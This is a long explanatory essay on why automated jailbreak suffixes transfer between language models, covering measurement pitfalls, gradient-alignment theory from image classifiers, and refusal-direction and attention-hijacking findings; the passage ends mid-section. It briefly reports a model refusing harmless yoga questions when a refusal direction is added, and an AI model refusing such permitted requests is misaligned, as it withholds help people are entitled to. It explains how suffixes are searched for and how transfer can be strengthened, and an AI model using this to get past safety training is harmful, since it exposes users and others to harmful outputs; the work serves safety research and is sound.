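# Do geometric accounts explain why jailbreak suffixes transfer between language models?

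## What it means for a jailbreak suffix to transfer

A jailbreak suffix is a string of text, usually meaningless to a reader, that gets a language model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. An automated search finds the string using a model whose weights are openly available, and a user then adds it to the end of the request. Some suffixes transfer, meaning that they also work on models the search did not use, including commercial systems whose weights are private. It is not obvious why gibberish fitted to one model should affect another, since models from different companies differ in size, training text and even how they split text into pieces.

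Researchers have offered several explanations for transfer since 2023. Many are geometric. They treat a model's internal state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and explain transfer by something that two models have in common in that space.

### Refusals, and what a suffix does to them

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). At that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse anything. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes this stage as a mix of supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, and preference optimisation, where it learns to favour answers that score higher with human raters or with a model trained on their ratings. Safety training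 is the part of post-training in which the examples and ratings favour refusing harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting models as obeying benign requests and refusing harmful ones.

Not every developer uses both methods, and the difference matters for transfer. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, divide open models into those trained for safety with preference optimisation, such as Llama 2 and Gemma, and those that learned to refuse only by imitation. The second group includes Vicuna, a small model fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT. Nearly every experiment on this subject uses Vicuna.

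Refusal is a learned behavior of the same network that writes the answers, though a commercial product may add a separate filter in front. The network can usually still produce the harmful answer, because safety training has only made refusal more likely. The search for a suffix looks for strings that make a compliant opening more probable. It does this by lowering the loss, which here is the negative logarithm of that opening's probability. To find promising changes, it uses the gradient, the list of slopes showing how the loss changes as the input changes. Once a model has begun to comply, it tends to continue, as Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) observed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

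### Source, target and transfer

A jailbreak suffix transfers when it succeeds on a model that played no part in the search that found it. The model used in the search is the source, and the model on which the suffix is then tried is the target. When source and target are the same model, the attack is direct, and its success needs no special explanation because the search was for a suffix that works on that model.

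A suffix fitted to some requests often works on other requests put to the same model. This is called cross-prompt transfer, and it is easy to confuse with transfer between models. Zou and colleagues fitted a single suffix to 25 harmful requests on Vicuna-7B, and it worked on 98 of 100 new ones. A suffix fitted the same way on Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 84 of 100. Cross-prompt transfer can be erratic. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found suffixes that failed on the prompt they were fitted to but succeeded on others. Because cross-prompt transfer involves only one model, an account of it could be correct without explaining why suffixes transfer between models.

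### Counting successes, and subtracting the ones that came free

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts for which a judge finds that the model complied. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, or another model. Baseline compliance is the share of the same prompts that the target model complies with when there is no suffix.

Suppose a target answers 40 of 100 harmful prompts unaided and 45 with a suffix attached. Its attack success rate is 45%, which sounds like a serious breach, yet the suffix has added only 5 points. A different target that goes from 0 to 45 has the same attack success rate, and there the suffix has done nine times as much. Only the second case is good evidence of transfer. Meade and colleagues therefore report the difference between the two rates,

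change in success = rate with the suffix − rate without it,

and set negative values to zero.

The difference is a net figure, so it can hide changes in both directions. A gain of 5 might mean that the model answered 15 prompts only with the suffix and 10 others only without it, perhaps because the extra text confused the model. Ball and colleagues avoid this in their charts by leaving out every prompt that the model already answers without the suffix. In the example, that leaves 60 prompts. If the suffix got the model to answer 5 of them and didn't stop it from answering any others, it worked on about 8% of the 60.

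Baselines this high do occur. Meade and colleagues found that Vicuna-7B, without any suffix, gave harmful answers to 8% of the prompts in one standard set and 35% in another, while Llama2-7B-Chat gave none in either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an evaluation in which baselines ran from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B, partly because several of the supposedly harmful prompts asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable policy forbids. A high baseline may reflect a weak model or a badly chosen test, and in both cases it inflates the attack success rate.

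The choice of judge matters as much. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested Vicuna-7B on 50 requests with and without suffixes and scored the results in three ways. Compliance rose from 30% to 90% when scored by a check for refusal phrases, from 4% to 36% when scored by a trained classifier, and from 24% to 34% when scored by a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. A single figure for transfer is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which sort of judge produced it.

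An attack's measured success also depends on the number of tries. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so a request that fails once may succeed later. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, ninety attempts give about a 60% chance. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 answers per prompt from Llama 2 7B Chat at a high randomness setting, with no attack, and for 83% of the prompts at least one answer counted as a success. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same effect at an ordinary setting, where their language-model judge found no compliance from Llama 2-7B on a single try and 50% when it could choose among a hundred. An attack that gets several tries should therefore be compared with a baseline that gets the same number.

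At least one large benchmark, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), tests the same prompts with and without an attack. Across eight open models and a range of known jailbreak types, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain prompts to 18.65% on attacked ones. That increase of 7.57 points is less than half of the rate under attack. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses when attacked.

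### The result of 2023

A paper by Zou and colleagues made transfer famous. They fitted three suffixes to 25 harmful requests, using Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together for two of the suffixes and adding two sizes of Guanaco, another small open model, for the third. Then they tested the suffixes on commercial models of the day with 388 requests that the search had not used. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

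| Target | No suffix | Better of two Vicuna suffixes | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 34.3 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The paper's body text gives slightly higher figures for the last column, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and other writers often repeat those.

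Baseline compliance was low, so subtracting it changes the results little. The suffix from all four source models still adds 45.6 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 21.1 for GPT-4. The gain also depends on which text is added. A plain instruction to open with a compliant phrase brought GPT-3.5 to only 5.7% and GPT-4 to 13.1%, and left the other three models at zero. The last column warrants more caution because it counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked, while the baseline tries each plain request only once. For PaLM-2, the researchers also drew eight answers per prompt and accepted any that complied. The judging was probably lenient too, since Meade and colleagues, who later reproduced part of the work, describe the original metric as a brittle match on strings of text.

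Some suffixes clearly transferred to models that their creators could not inspect, but success varied by model. The suffixes rarely worked on Claude 2, and they worked on Claude 1 only when the source models included Guanaco. Zou and colleagues suggested that the success rate was high on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers and was in some sense a copy of it. They also found that, as the search went on, the loss on the source models kept falling or levelled out, while the success rate on the commercial models rose for a time and then declined. The suffix that best fits the source models is evidently not always the one that transfers best, and an account of transfer should address this difference.

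These models are all old, and later attempts to reproduce the effect on a wider set of open models often failed. Even so, the result raised the question that the explanations are meant to answer.

### Directions and angles

The geometric explanations use the idea of an activation, the long list of numbers a model computes for each token at each layer as it reads a prompt. This list can be treated as a point in space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point, so an activation has a direction. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the idea.

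Imagine a model with two-number activations, and suppose that moving from harmless prompts to harmful ones shifts the average activation by 4 along the first axis and 3 along the second. The arrow (4, 3) is then the direction that separates the two kinds of prompt in this model. (The refusal direction, which has a section to itself below, is an arrow of this sort.) Now take a harmful prompt whose activation is (3, 4). To see how closely it lines up with the arrow, multiply the matching coordinates, add, and divide by the two lengths. This gives the cosine of the angle between them:

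(3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96.

A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and −1 means opposite directions. If a suffix moves the activation to (3, −4), the sum becomes 12 − 12, so the cosine falls to 0 and the prompt no longer looks harmful when measured along that arrow.

A second model could do everything the first one does but store it rotated by a quarter circle, so that each point (x, y) sits at (−y, x). Its separating arrow is then (−3, 4), and the harmful prompt sits at (−4, 3). The cosine between them is still 0.96, because the rotation changes no angle inside the model. Yet the cosine between the first model's arrow (4, 3) and the second model's arrow (−3, 4) is zero. Two models can therefore have identical internal geometry even when comparing their coordinates directly shows no similarity. Real models often also differ in their number of coordinates,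 which makes a direct comparison undefined. Gradients are easier to compare if they are taken at the input and both models split text into the same tokens, because the slopes then refer to the same possible changes of text.

### What an explanation of transfer has to supply

If a suffix moves the target model's activations away from the direction associated with refusal, that may well explain why the target complied. It doesn't fully explain transfer, because the same explanation would apply if the search had run on the target itself. A geometric account must also explain why a search that used only the source model found a suffix that has this effect on the target. To do so, it must identify a measurable relation between the two models that makes a suffix fitted to one likely to work on the other. If the relation is real, transfer should be stronger between models that are more closely related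 in this way, even when the targets are equally easy to jailbreak.

Measurements by Ball and colleagues suggest that this distinction matters in practice. They used three quantities, defined relative to the refusal direction, to predict which suffixes would succeed. For suffixes fitted to Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct and tried on other prompts to the same model, these quantities together accounted for about 69% of the variation in success. For suffixes fitted to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and tried on Qwen, the share was about 35%. For suffixes fitted to Qwen and tried on Llama, it was 4%, but so few of those suffixes worked that this figure is weak evidence. In this one pair of small models, the features that explain success within a model explain less of it when the suffix was fitted to the other model.

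There are five views on why suffixes transfer, three of them geometric. On the aligned-gradients view, the gradients of the source and target point in similar directions, so a change of input that lowers the loss on the source also lowers it on the target. This view grew out of work on image classifiers, where Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, found that the decision boundaries of different models lie close together. The refusal-direction view is that a suffix works by suppressing a direction that controls refusal in both source and target. It builds on work by Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction can switch refusal on or off in each of 13 open chat models. On the similar-representations view, which Angell and colleagues defend, a suffix exploits a flaw in how the source represents its input, and a target has the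 same flaw if it places the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart.

The remaining two views do not require the models' internals to match. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that models with similar training compute similar outputs from similar inputs, so an attack made of ordinary text carries over even where the internal geometry differs. On the weak-targets view, some models have such shallow safety training that suffixes from many different sources will break them, so the source hardly matters. Meade and colleagues supply much of the evidence for this view.

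## The view from image classifiers: aligned loss gradients

Transfer puzzled computer vision researchers about ten years before anyone fitted a jailbreak suffix. An image classifier takes a picture as a list of pixel values and returns a label, such as "pug". Small pixel changes calculated from the classifier's gradient can make it return the wrong label, even though the picture looks the same to a person. Such a picture is called an adversarial example. Many adversarial examples made for one classifier also fool others, including some with a different design.

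For classifiers, the aligned-gradients view can be written as a formula that shows what to measure to test it.

### How a step on the source moves the target

Let L_S and L_T be the losses of the source and the target on the correct label of a picture x. The attacker wants the target's loss to go up. (With a suffix, the search wants the loss on a compliant opening to go down, which flips the signs and changes nothing else.) Let g_S and g_T be the two gradients at x. If the attacker adds a small change δ to the picture, the target's loss changes by about

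L_T(x + δ) − L_T(x) ≈ δ · g_T,

where the dot is the same multiply-and-add step as in the cosine. The attacker can't compute g_T, because the target's weights are private. The best available move is a step along the source's gradient. A step of length e in that direction is δ = e × g_S / |g_S|, where |g_S| is the length, or norm, of the gradient. Putting this into the first line gives

rise in the target's loss ≈ e × |g_T| × cos(g_S, g_T).

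*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derived this result. When the source and the target are the same model, the cosine is 1 and the loss rises by e × |g_T|. The cosine is therefore the fraction of a direct attack's effect that remains when the attack is computed on a different model.

Suppose the step has length 0.5, the target's gradient has norm 4, and the cosine is 0.1. The transferred attack raises the target's loss by 0.5 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.2. A direct attack of the same length would raise it by 2.0. To get 2.0 by transfer, the attacker would need a step ten times as long, and the slope would have to stay constant over that distance.

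A cosine of 0.1 between two gradients is a lot of alignment in a space with many dimensions, even though the angle is about 84 degrees. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 coordinates at three colour values per pixel. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in size, which here is 1/388, or a little under 0.003. A cosine of 0.1 is nearly forty times that. The true chance level for real gradients is probably somewhat higher, because neighbouring pixels tend to have related slopes.

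The formula also contains |g_T|, which measures how steep the target's loss is and doesn't depend on the source. A target with norm 8 and cosine 0.05 has the same rise in loss, 0.2, as a target with norm 4 and cosine 0.1, though the first is more fragile and the second is more like the source. For this reason Demontis and colleagues call alignment only a relative measure of transfer. An attacker can use it to choose between two sources for a given target, but not to predict which of two targets the attack will succeed on.

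### What the image experiments found

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on small models, ranging from linear classifiers to neural networks with two hidden layers. They trained a simpler and a more complex version of each kind. In one experiment the classifiers had to tell handwritten eights from nines, and in another, malicious Android apps from legitimate ones. In the digit experiment, the source and target models learned from separate sets of examples.

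The better aligned two models' gradients were, the closer a transferred attack came to doing as much damage as a direct one, and the correlation was statistically significant. Gradient size also mattered. Within each kind of model, the simpler version had smaller gradients and was harder to attack.

The simpler versions were also better sources of attacks. Their loss surfaces are smoother and change less when the training examples change, so an attack on them is less likely to depend on a quirk of one model. Simple sources trained on only a fifth of the digit data produced attacks that transferred about as well.

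These results are correlations, but *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) tests an intervention, a training method that pushes an image model's gradients towards a right angle with those of a reference model. The resulting models resisted transferred attacks much better than ordinary ones. The formula predicts this if the cosine falls, but this training could also shrink the target's gradients, which would protect it for a different reason.

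Attacks transferred between large networks even though their gradients were barely aligned. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, using 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. The average cosine between two networks' gradients ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, so the gradients were almost at right angles without any special training. An untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model returns any wrong label, still fooled the other networks 61% to 95% of the time. Random noise of about the same strength fooled them 14% to 33% of the time, so the direction of the change mattered a good deal.

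Part of the explanation is that cosines of 0.01 to 0.04, though small, are still roughly 4 to 16 times the typical random cosine for inputs of this size. The attacks that transferred well were also large, changing pixels by about 23 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. When Liu and colleagues kept the average change to between 1.2 and 1.6, the attack always fooled its own source but fooled the other networks at most 16% of the time. The longer step made up for poor alignment, as the formula requires. The numbers fit only loosely, because these cosines imply a step 25 to 100 times as long as the smallest one that fools the source, and the large attacks were 15 to 19 times as long as the small ones. But the small attacks were probably not the smallest that would have worked on the source, so the comparison is rough.

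Over such a distance, the gradient at the original picture is also a poor guide to the change in the target's loss, because that change is the sum of the slopes along the path, which vary. For one example photograph, Liu and colleagues drew the region in which each network gave the right label. The edges of these regions nearly coincided, which is consistent with what Tramèr and colleagues reported about decision boundaries. Two networks can evidently have similar boundaries even when their loss increases fastest in different directions at a given point.

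Targeted attacks, which succeed only if the model returns a wrong label the attacker chose in advance, transferred much less often. They worked almost every time on the source network, but another network returned the chosen label only 0% to 4% of the time, and making the changes larger did not help. When Liu and colleagues fitted the attack to four networks at once and tried it on a fifth, the rate rose to between 11% and 46%.

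A simple model shows why using several sources might help. Suppose each network's gradient has length 1 and is the sum of a shared part and a private part, all at right angles to one another. If the shared part has length 0.2, the cosine between two networks' gradients is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, the top of the range that Liu and colleagues measured. Averaging the gradients of 24 such networks leaves the shared part at 0.2, while the private parts largely cancel and shrink to about 0.2 as well. The cosine between this average and the gradient of a new network is then 0.04 / 0.283, or about 0.14, more than three times the value for a single source. Gradients that look almost unrelated can therefore share a component that an attack can use, as long as averaging over sources shrinks the rest.

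The benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows how much image attacks have improved since then. The table gives the percentage of pictures on which an untargeted attack fooled each network. Every attack was generated on ResNet-50 and could change each colour value by at most 16 out of 255.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
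| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
| Best newer method | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 |

Ten-step attacks work far better than one-step attacks on the source network but worse on every other network. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the longer search exploits details that only the source has. Similar overfitting may explain the late fall in transfer that Zou and colleagues saw. Momentum, which blends each gradient with earlier ones, restores the lost transfer. The best newer method adds up gradients over many altered versions of the problem, and it transfers even to ViT, a vision transformer whose design differs greatly from ResNet's. Wang and colleagues also find that attacks transfer better when they end in a flat region of the source's loss, or when they disturb middle-layer features that different networks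 share.

Targeted transfer is still harder. The best targeted method averages 56.6% across the benchmark's models, compared with 91.2% for the best untargeted one, and most targeted methods score close to zero against four of the five defences.

For images, the gradient account explains transfer fairly well if "gradient" means the broad slope of the loss over a neighbourhood around an image, but less well if it means the gradient at the image itself.

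### From pixels to tokens

Zou and colleagues asked in 2023 whether attacks on language models would follow the same pattern as attacks on vision systems. The first difficulty for the gradient account is that text can't vary smoothly. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a token can only be replaced by another token. The model looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, and no text corresponds to the points between embeddings. Two earlier search methods treated text as if it could vary smoothly, and Zou and colleagues report that neither ever produced its exact target output.

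The gradient does still give an estimate of what a swap will do. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position, then replacing token a with token b changes the loss by about

g · (E_b − E_a),

where E_a and E_b are the two embeddings. This is the same first-order formula as before, with a jump between embeddings in place of the small step δ. The trouble is that the jump may be long, and a linear estimate gets worse with distance.

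The loss L(x) = (x − 1)² shows the effect. At x = 0 the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. For a step to x = 0.1, the slope predicts a fall of 0.2, and the true fall is 0.19. For a step to x = 3, the slope predicts a fall of 6, but the loss rises by 3.

The problem also arises outside jailbreaking. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which describes a search for tokens that language models handle abnormally, notes that such estimates are most accurate close to the current token. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) took the swaps that the gradient rated as most promising and compared their predicted ranking with their ranking by true effect on the loss. Over 640 samples, the agreement was 0.044, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This may make the gradient look worse than it is, because the comparison covers only swaps already on the shortlist. The gradient could still be useful for telling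 the shortlist from the rest of the vocabulary.

The usual search method allows for this weakness by using the gradient only to propose candidates and then choosing among them by their true loss, as *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) explains. A finished suffix therefore reflects the source's actual loss at many points, and depends only modestly on the gradient at any one of them. This weakens the case for measuring cosines at all. If the source's gradient predicts so little about how a swap will affect the source, the angle between that gradient and the target's can't predict much about how the swap will affect the target.

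### Models that split text differently

The angle between two language models' gradients often can't be measured, because a cosine needs two lists of numbers whose entries refer to the same things. Two image classifiers that take the same pixels meet this condition, but two language models may have different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. One tokenizer might cut "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful", while another cuts it into "unh", "elp" and "ful". The first model then has gradients at two positions and the second at three, and the slope for replacing "elp" has no counterpart in the first model.

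Vicuna and Llama 2 share a tokenizer, so their gradients can be compared number by number, with one number for every token in the vocabulary at every position. But GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 split text differently from Vicuna, and suffixes fitted to Vicuna worked on both. The gradient account in its original form is therefore not well defined for the results that made transfer famous. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) notes that attackers face the same obstacle, because a gradient-based search over several models usually needs them to share a tokenizer.

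The suffix itself avoids this problem because it is transferred as ordinary text, which each target model tokenizes in its own way. Measures of representational similarity also avoid it, because they don't match one model's coordinates with another's.

### Is a suffix a targeted attack?

A jailbreak suffix is optimized to make one particular opening of the reply more probable, so the search for one resembles a targeted attack on an image classifier. If the resemblance were close, a suffix fitted to a single model would almost never transfer, and fitting it to several models would make transfer much more likely. The results of Zou and colleagues only partly match these predictions. Adding Guanaco to the source models greatly raised the success rate on Claude 1 but slightly lowered it on GPT-4.

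The resemblance is weaker in what counts as success. A targeted image attack has to produce one particular label out of 1,000. Liu and colleagues examined planes through the space of images, each containing one network's gradient direction, and found at most 21 different labels in any plane, so most target labels were absent. A jailbreak succeeds if the model complies, whatever the first words of its answer, and the main alternative is refusal. If these were the only two outcomes, pushing a model out of one would push it into the other, and targeted and untargeted attacks would be the same. The classifiers that Demontis and colleagues studied had only two classes, and alignment predicted transfer well between them. A language model can also produce nonsense or a harmless, irrelevant answer, so a suffix attack probably falls somewhere between a targeted and an untargeted attack.

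Suffix attacks are less constrained than image attacks. An adversarial image has to look unchanged, which limits the length of the step, and in experiments by Liu and colleagues, longer steps raised transfer from almost none to a lot. A suffix doesn't have to look like anything in particular, and the search can replace every token in it, so weak gradient alignment with the target model might matter less than it does for images.

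### What would count as evidence

Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of gradient alignment between two language models, so the claim that their gradients align is, for now, an inference from work on image classifiers. Ball and colleagues mention gradient similarity as one of the theories of transfer between image classifiers, but then study features of the refusal direction.

Suffixes found without gradients also transfer, as Nurlanov and colleagues showed with older versions of GPT and Gemini. This is consistent with the account, which depends on the shape of the two models' losses and not on how the attacker explored them. A search without gradients can reach the same low-loss suffix as one that follows them, and that suffix will transfer if the second model's loss is also low there.

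A better test would check whether the same changes of text help on both models, without using gradients. One could take a prompt with some text after it, make a few hundred small edits to that text, and compute how much each edit changes each model's loss on the same opening words of a response. One could then rank the edits by their effect on each model and measure how well the two rankings agree. The tokenizers don't need to match, because each model splits the edited text in its own way. The test also doesn't depend on a linear estimate, because it uses true losses.

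The usual measure of agreement between rankings is Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (k(k² − 1)),

where k is the number of edits and d is the difference between an edit's two ranks. Say there are four edits, which the source ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and the target ranks 2, 1, 3, 4. Two edits have moved by one place, so the sum of d² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

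Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) came close to running this test in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*. To make suffix searches faster, they used a small model to screen candidate edits before evaluating them with the large model. They decided how much to rely on the small model by comparing the two models' rankings of a sample of edits, each of which changed a single token. The small model was GPT-2, and the large ones were Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B. Their agreement score replaces the 6 in Spearman's formula with a 3, so it runs from 0 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. They describe 0 as the absence of agreement, which is a little misleading because unrelated rankings score about 0.5.

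With the screening, searches on Llama-2-7B-chat ran several times faster and succeeded at least as often as before. This doesn't prove that the rankings agreed, because Zhao and colleagues suspect that some of the improvement came from added randomness, which even a useless filter would provide. Changing the small model gives better evidence. The success rate on Llama-2-7B-chat was 91% with Sheared LLaMA, a cut-down relative of the target, 85% with GPT-2, and 57% with Flan-T5, which has a different design. If the filter had only added noise, the choice of small model should have made little difference. Zhao and colleagues also point out that agreement can vary widely with the text that the edits start from, so a single score for a pair of models could hide much of that variation.

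GPT-2 complicates this explanation of jailbreaks because it has no safety training and doesn't refuse anything. If its rankings of edits still resemble those of Llama-2-7B-chat, the similarity must come from something other than refusal, such as which words make a cheerful opening sound natural. That similarity might help a suffix transfer, but it would come from general patterns of language that almost every model has learned. A proper test would therefore repeat the measurement on harmless prompts and check whether the models' rankings are more similar for harmful prompts than these shared patterns can explain. As in a test of any account of transfer, the target models would also have to be equally easy to jailbreak.

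The test could also help explain the decline in transfer that Zou and colleagues saw late in their searches. If overfitting is the cause, two models should agree on most edits early in a search and on fewer later, as the suffix comes to depend on details of the source model. If agreement stays high to the end while transfer falls, something else must be the cause, perhaps that making a compliant opening likely doesn't always produce a full answer.

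## The view that suffixes suppress a refusal direction

The refusal-direction view starts with what happens inside a model when a suffix works, whereas gradients describe only how the model's loss responds to changes in the text. On this view, a direction in activation space controls whether a model refuses, and a suffix transfers if the same text suppresses the refusal direction in both models.

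### A direction that turns refusal on and off

Arditi and colleagues found the direction by subtraction. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones and averaged the activations for each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts.

The averages differ across layers and tokens, so each model yields many candidates for r. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on other prompts and chose the one for each model whose removal most reduced refusals of harmful prompts. The chosen candidate also had to cause refusals of harmless prompts when added and barely change the replies to harmless prompts when removed.

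Removing a direction means subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it. In the two-number model used earlier, r was (4, 3), with length 5, and a harmful prompt sat at (3, 4). The part of that activation along r has length 24/5 = 4.8. Subtracting it leaves (−0.84, 1.12), which is at a right angle to r, so the activation no longer contains any information about where the prompt lay along r. Adding r to a harmless prompt at (−1, 1) moves it to (−1 + 4, 1 + 3) = (3, 4), where the harmful prompt started.

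Removing the direction made the 13 models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The effect of removing the direction was fairly specific to refusal, since scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by less than 1% on average, though every model did worse on a test of truthfulness.

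This is the strongest part of the case, because Arditi and colleagues changed the direction and watched refusal change with it. But the direction doesn't fully control refusal in every model. On a second set of harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 79.9% after the direction was removed, but with only 22.6% when it also had its default system prompt, a standing instruction to be safe. Qwen 7B complied with more than 70% with or without its system prompt. Llama 2 seems to have some way to refuse without the direction. Arditi and colleagues also warn that the name "refusal direction" describes only what the direction does, and that the direction may represent harm or danger. Other researchers have since asked whether refusal has one direction or several, which a later section discusses.

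### One suffix on one small model

Arditi and colleagues tested whether suffixes act on this direction. They generated 100 suffixes for Qwen 1.8B Chat and picked one that worked on a wide range of requests. They then ran 128 harmful requests through the model three times: alone, with the suffix, and with random text of the same length. Each time, they measured the cosine similarity between r and the activation at the last token before the reply.

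The cosine was high for the plain harmful requests and stayed high when they were followed by random text. With the suffix, it fell close to its level for harmless requests. The random-text result rules out the possibility that any extra words would have had the same effect.

Arditi and colleagues also traced part of the cause to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens by each collecting a weighted mixture of what earlier tokens hold. They looked at the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads drew mainly on the harmful request when there was no suffix, but when the suffix was attached they drew on it instead, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply.

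The evidence is weak because it comes from one suffix on one small model. Arditi and colleagues wanted to study more suffixes, but had trouble finding ones that worked across prompts and transferred across models. They also note that the earlier paper *Representation Engineering* (2023) concluded the opposite, that suffixes have little effect on a model's representation of harmfulness. That paper studied two kinds of jailbreak on Vicuna.

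### How a suffix crowds out the request

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) later tested the attention finding on many more suffixes in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They fitted 1,200 suffixes to Gemma2-2B, each to a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. They repeated some of the analysis on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. These results cover transfer between requests, not between models, because each suffix was tested only on the model it was fitted to.

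A jailbreak suffix acts mainly through the few fixed tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of a chat model's reply. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to these tokens, the jailbreaks consistently failed, even though the words of the reply could still draw on the suffix directly. They also took the attention outputs at the fixed tokens from a successful jailbreak and inserted them into a failed attempt at the same request, and most of the failed attempts then succeeded.

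To see what happens at those tokens, they split the attention output at the last one into contributions from different parts of the prompt. Suppose the total is (4, 3), of which the suffix supplies (4, 2) and the harmful request supplies (0, 1). The suffix's share, measured along the total, is

(4×4 + 2×3) / (4×4 + 3×3) = 22/25 = 0.88,

and the request's share is 3/25 = 0.12. On Gemma2-2B, the fitted suffixes contributed more than one and a half times as much as other kinds of added text, including jailbreaks written by people. The share of the harmful request shrank to almost nothing in the later layers.

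Suffixes with a larger share also worked on more requests. Over 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 at the layer where it was strongest. Ben-Tov and colleagues found the same trend when they looked only at attempts that the model refused. This suggests that the trend doesn't arise only because a model that is about to comply has different activations from one that is about to refuse.

They measured the size of the suffix's contribution but not its direction, so the connection with the refusal direction is an inference. It is a natural inference, because if little of the harmful request reaches the last token, little can move the activation towards refusal.

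### Three measurements for a prompt and a suffix

The largest test of the refusal-direction view is the study by Ball and colleagues, which they published in revised form in June 2026. It rests on three quantities. Let a be the activation for a prompt on its own, taken at the end of the instruction, and let a′ be the activation for the same prompt with a suffix. Then

refusal connectivity = a · r

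suffix push = a · r − a′ · r

orthogonal shift = length of the part of (a′ − a) at a right angle to r.

Refusal connectivity is how strongly the prompt triggers the refusal direction without a suffix. Suffix push is how much the suffix lowers the activation along that direction, and orthogonal shift is every other change the suffix makes to the activation.

In the earlier example, r is (4, 3), the prompt sits at (3, 4), and a suffix moves it to (3, −4). The refusal connectivity is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 without the suffix and 12 − 12 = 0 with it, so the push is 24. Dividing by the length of r gives a distance of 24/5 = 4.8 along r. The activation has moved by 8, so by Pythagoras the sideways part, which is the orthogonal shift, is √(8² − 4.8²) = 6.4. This suffix has therefore moved the prompt further sideways than away from refusal.

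With two coordinates, only one line is perpendicular to the refusal direction. A real model has thousands of perpendicular directions, and the orthogonal shift combines movement along them into a single length. Two suffixes with the same orthogonal shift may have changed the activation in completely different ways, so there is less reason to expect the size of this shift to have a consistent effect.

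### Forty thousand suffixes on four models

Ball and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They generated 10,000 suffixes for each model, 100 for each of 100 harmful prompts, starting each search from a different random state. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to judge the replies. A research assistant checked 2,000 of these judgments and agreed with 98.65% of them.

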